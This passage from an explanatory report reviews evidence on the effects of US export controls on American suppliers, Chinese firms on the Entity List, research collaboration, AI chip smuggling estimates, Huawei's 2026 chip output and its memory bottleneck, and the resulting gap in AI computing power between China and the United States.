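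## Measured effects on suppliers, research ties and China's chip industry

China's draft list is too new to have measurable effects, but the United States has restricted named Chinese companies for long enough that economists can compare hundreds of firms. They find that American suppliers lost Chinese customers without replacing them, and that Chinese companies on the Entity List shrank but did not become noticeably less solvent. The evidence on AI chips is mostly estimates, which suggest that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with foreign parts.

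### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It followed each supplier from three years before the listing to three years after, and compared it with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a restricted customer.

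The suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that other customers would pass goods on to restricted companies or be restricted themselves. Over the next three years the suppliers did not gain significantly more customers in the United States or in allied countries.

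In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's share price fell 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value. Multiplying that loss by 156 suppliers gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion. Suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, while their investment didn't change significantly.

The $130 billion reflects what investors expected, and a few very large companies can dominate such an average. The researchers left 17 suppliers out of the revenue and employment figures because investors had reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer. Leaving them out may make the losses look larger, but the results were similar, though noisier, with them included.

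Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that American mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower returns and responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

Suppliers' failure to find new customers probably does not apply to AI chips in 2026, because the customer data end in 2023 and demand for AI chips has since outgrown supply. Some buyers have offered double the regular price for scarce manufacturing inputs, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nvidia could therefore lose nearly all its Chinese data center sales and still grow quickly, while a maker of ordinary electronics may not have other buyers waiting.

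Researchers disagree about whether the controls also reduce American innovation. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, reports declines in innovation and financial performance among suppliers to listed companies. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no impact from the recent chip controls. Both findings could be right if suppliers that lost a customer cut back but the chip industry as a whole did not.

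More American companies are now exposed to such losses. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Its estimates of the harm to companies come from the 2014 restrictions on Russia, so they may not accurately predict the harm from losing customers in China.

### What happened to Chinese companies on the list

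In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), of the American research organization MITRE, compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. After listing, revenue fell by an average of 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. They found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which indicates whether a company can meet its debts.

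The solvency result offers the companies limited reassurance because the study required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any company that failed quickly. The sample also covers only a small part of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list. Before listing, the average company in it had about 640 employees and revenue of 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million), so the losses are a poor guide to the effect on Huawei. Hygon, which joined the list in 2019, has grown rapidly. Some of the missing revenue may have moved to related companies that the researchers could not observe.

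Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number overall. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, especially those in allied countries. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML for years before the Netherlands restricted the sales. But the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacements were as good. The fall in the restricted companies' revenue suggests many were not, or that customers had become wary of companies on the list.

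### Did the controls make Chinese firms more inventive?

The most careful evidence that controls encourage innovation concerns a rule that took effect in 2007. BIS had proposed in 2006 to restrict exports to China in 77 product categories with possible military uses, but it dropped 18 of them from the final rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

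Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and imports from all countries by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies increased research spending by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base, so the increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier a year.

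The increase in patents held up in most of the study's further tests, but the increase in research spending was not statistically significant when the researchers matched companies more closely. The researchers also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, and their innovation data end in 2013.

Studies of the Entity List give conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), examined 182 Chinese companies on the list and found that the number and quality of their patents declined. Zhang et al. (2025) studied companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being placed on the Entity List increased patent applications and research spending.

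The World Bank study suggests that the results disagree partly because losing a supplier gives a company a reason to develop a replacement, whereas losing a research partner removes some of the people who could help. The entire decline in that study came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and companies with many patents of their own had smaller declines. The measures also differ, because Cao and colleagues took account of how often each patent was cited by later ones, while a simple count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major invention.

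Neither result transfers easily to AI chips. A company that cannot import a component may be able to design its own in a few years, but making a competitive AI chip also requires advanced factories and memory, which the United States restricts as well.

### Joint research after the listings

The clearest case of declining research cooperation involves seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defense industry, all of which were on the Entity List by the end of 2020. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) covers more than 360,000 of their publications. Papers with American co-authors increased from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, while papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in other countries kept increasing until 2023.

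Only the American partnerships declined, which the pandemic alone would not explain. The United States also denied visas to growing numbers of students and staff from these universities, and Lu and Xiao do not separate the effects of visa denials from those of export controls. They write that they have not yet quantified the causal effect. The EAR does not cover published research, so caution, visas and funding probably account for more of the decline than refused licenses do.

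*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), a broader study, casts doubt on the idea that controls drove researchers out of sensitive subjects. It examined China's publications in 27 fields from 2018 to 2025. The share with foreign co-authors fell in every field, but the pattern was not what deterrence would produce. The study also found that computer science papers with Chinese authors used fewer security-related terms even as such terms became more common worldwide. Researchers may have changed how they described their work instead of giving it up, which would make it harder to measure cooperation by searching for sensitive words.

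Patents allow a better comparison. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in China in fields that US policy restricted with applications in other fields. American applications fell by 12 to 40 percent more in the restricted fields, while applicants from China and other countries showed no significant decline. The controls are a more likely cause here because the pandemic affected all these groups and companies do not need visas to apply for patents. The decline could reflect smaller expected sales in China as well as less sharing of knowledge.

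### How many chips reached China despite the controls

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two H100s. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

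The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted the figure down for false or failed cases and up for undetected ones, which gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines both estimates.

The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1 million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch AI considers rates from 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

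Two disputed cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in the first method's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that it diverted nothing.

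Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 452,000 H100s. These figures do not independently confirm Epoch AI's, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method.

Customs records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling that does not depend on guessing how much of it is detected. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. Countries sometimes record the same shipment differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

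None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output would equal 23 million. The chips that US officials had approved for China by May would have added roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

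Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Only about one in six of its chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM.

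| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly stockpiled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. TrendForce reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started small-scale production of a newer type of high-bandwidth memory and plans a large expansion in 2027. The price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose by about a third during 2026, which suggests that demand exceeded supply.

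Manufacturing is another limit. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC. It takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's earlier growth depended on TSMC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC.

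Other Chinese companies add to China's output of AI chips but compete for the same memory. Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

### The gap in computing power and in models

Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It compares better for running finished models because it reads memory slightly faster than the H100, though only half as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's less mature software also makes training harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

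Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while IFP estimates the American share at roughly 75 percent. The gap is unlikely to close soon. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than Nvidia's output in 2026. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than China's 9 percent share.

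Their models appear much closer in capability to American ones than an eightfold gap in computing power would suggest. In an account of China's draft export list, Rong counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the ten most capable models in the world. But a ranking does not show how far a model is behind the leader, and comparisons of released models leave out unreleased ones. Test scores also do not measure how many experiments a developer can run or how many customers it can serve, both of which depend on computing power.

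*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that Chinese developers can innovate under the controls. DeepSeek used its chips efficiently, but its H800s had as much computing power as H100s, so its success is weak evidence that efficient design can make up for a severe shortage.

### Slower AI and faster self-reliance

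Export controls can slow Chinese AI and speed up China's self-reliance at the same time. Suppose a country imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 5. If controls cut imports to 20 and local companies respond by making 15, the locally made share rises from 5 to 43 percent, but the total falls from 105 units to 35.

China's position in 2026 resembles this example. Chinese AI companies have paid high prices for Nvidia chips, applied for millions more and rented others abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if local chips met their needs. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are unintentionally making China's push for independence more urgent and unified. Cambricon's growth and CXMT's expansion fit that argument, but Huawei's growth fits less well because much of it came from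 foreign dies and memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally.

The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. Limits on finished chips bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but limits on memory and factory equipment reduce what they can produce. Removing only the chip limits would probably help Chinese AI developers and hurt Huawei, while removing only the equipment limits would help Huawei.

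No one knows how much of either change the controls caused. Liu and colleagues could compare restricted products with similar ones that BIS had dropped from its list. A similar comparison isn't possible for the leading AI chips because BIS restricted them all together, and no one can observe what would have happened in China without the controls. Chinese developers would have bought more from Nvidia, but Huawei might also have designed better chips than it does now, because TSMC could have kept making them.

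Beijing supported its chip industry long before 2022 and later restricted Nvidia's chips itself, so some of the demand for Huawei's products comes from Chinese policy. The effect of the export controls is even harder to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip controls, and demand for AI chips then surged around the world. Chinese companies would have invested heavily in chips in those years even if BIS had done nothing.
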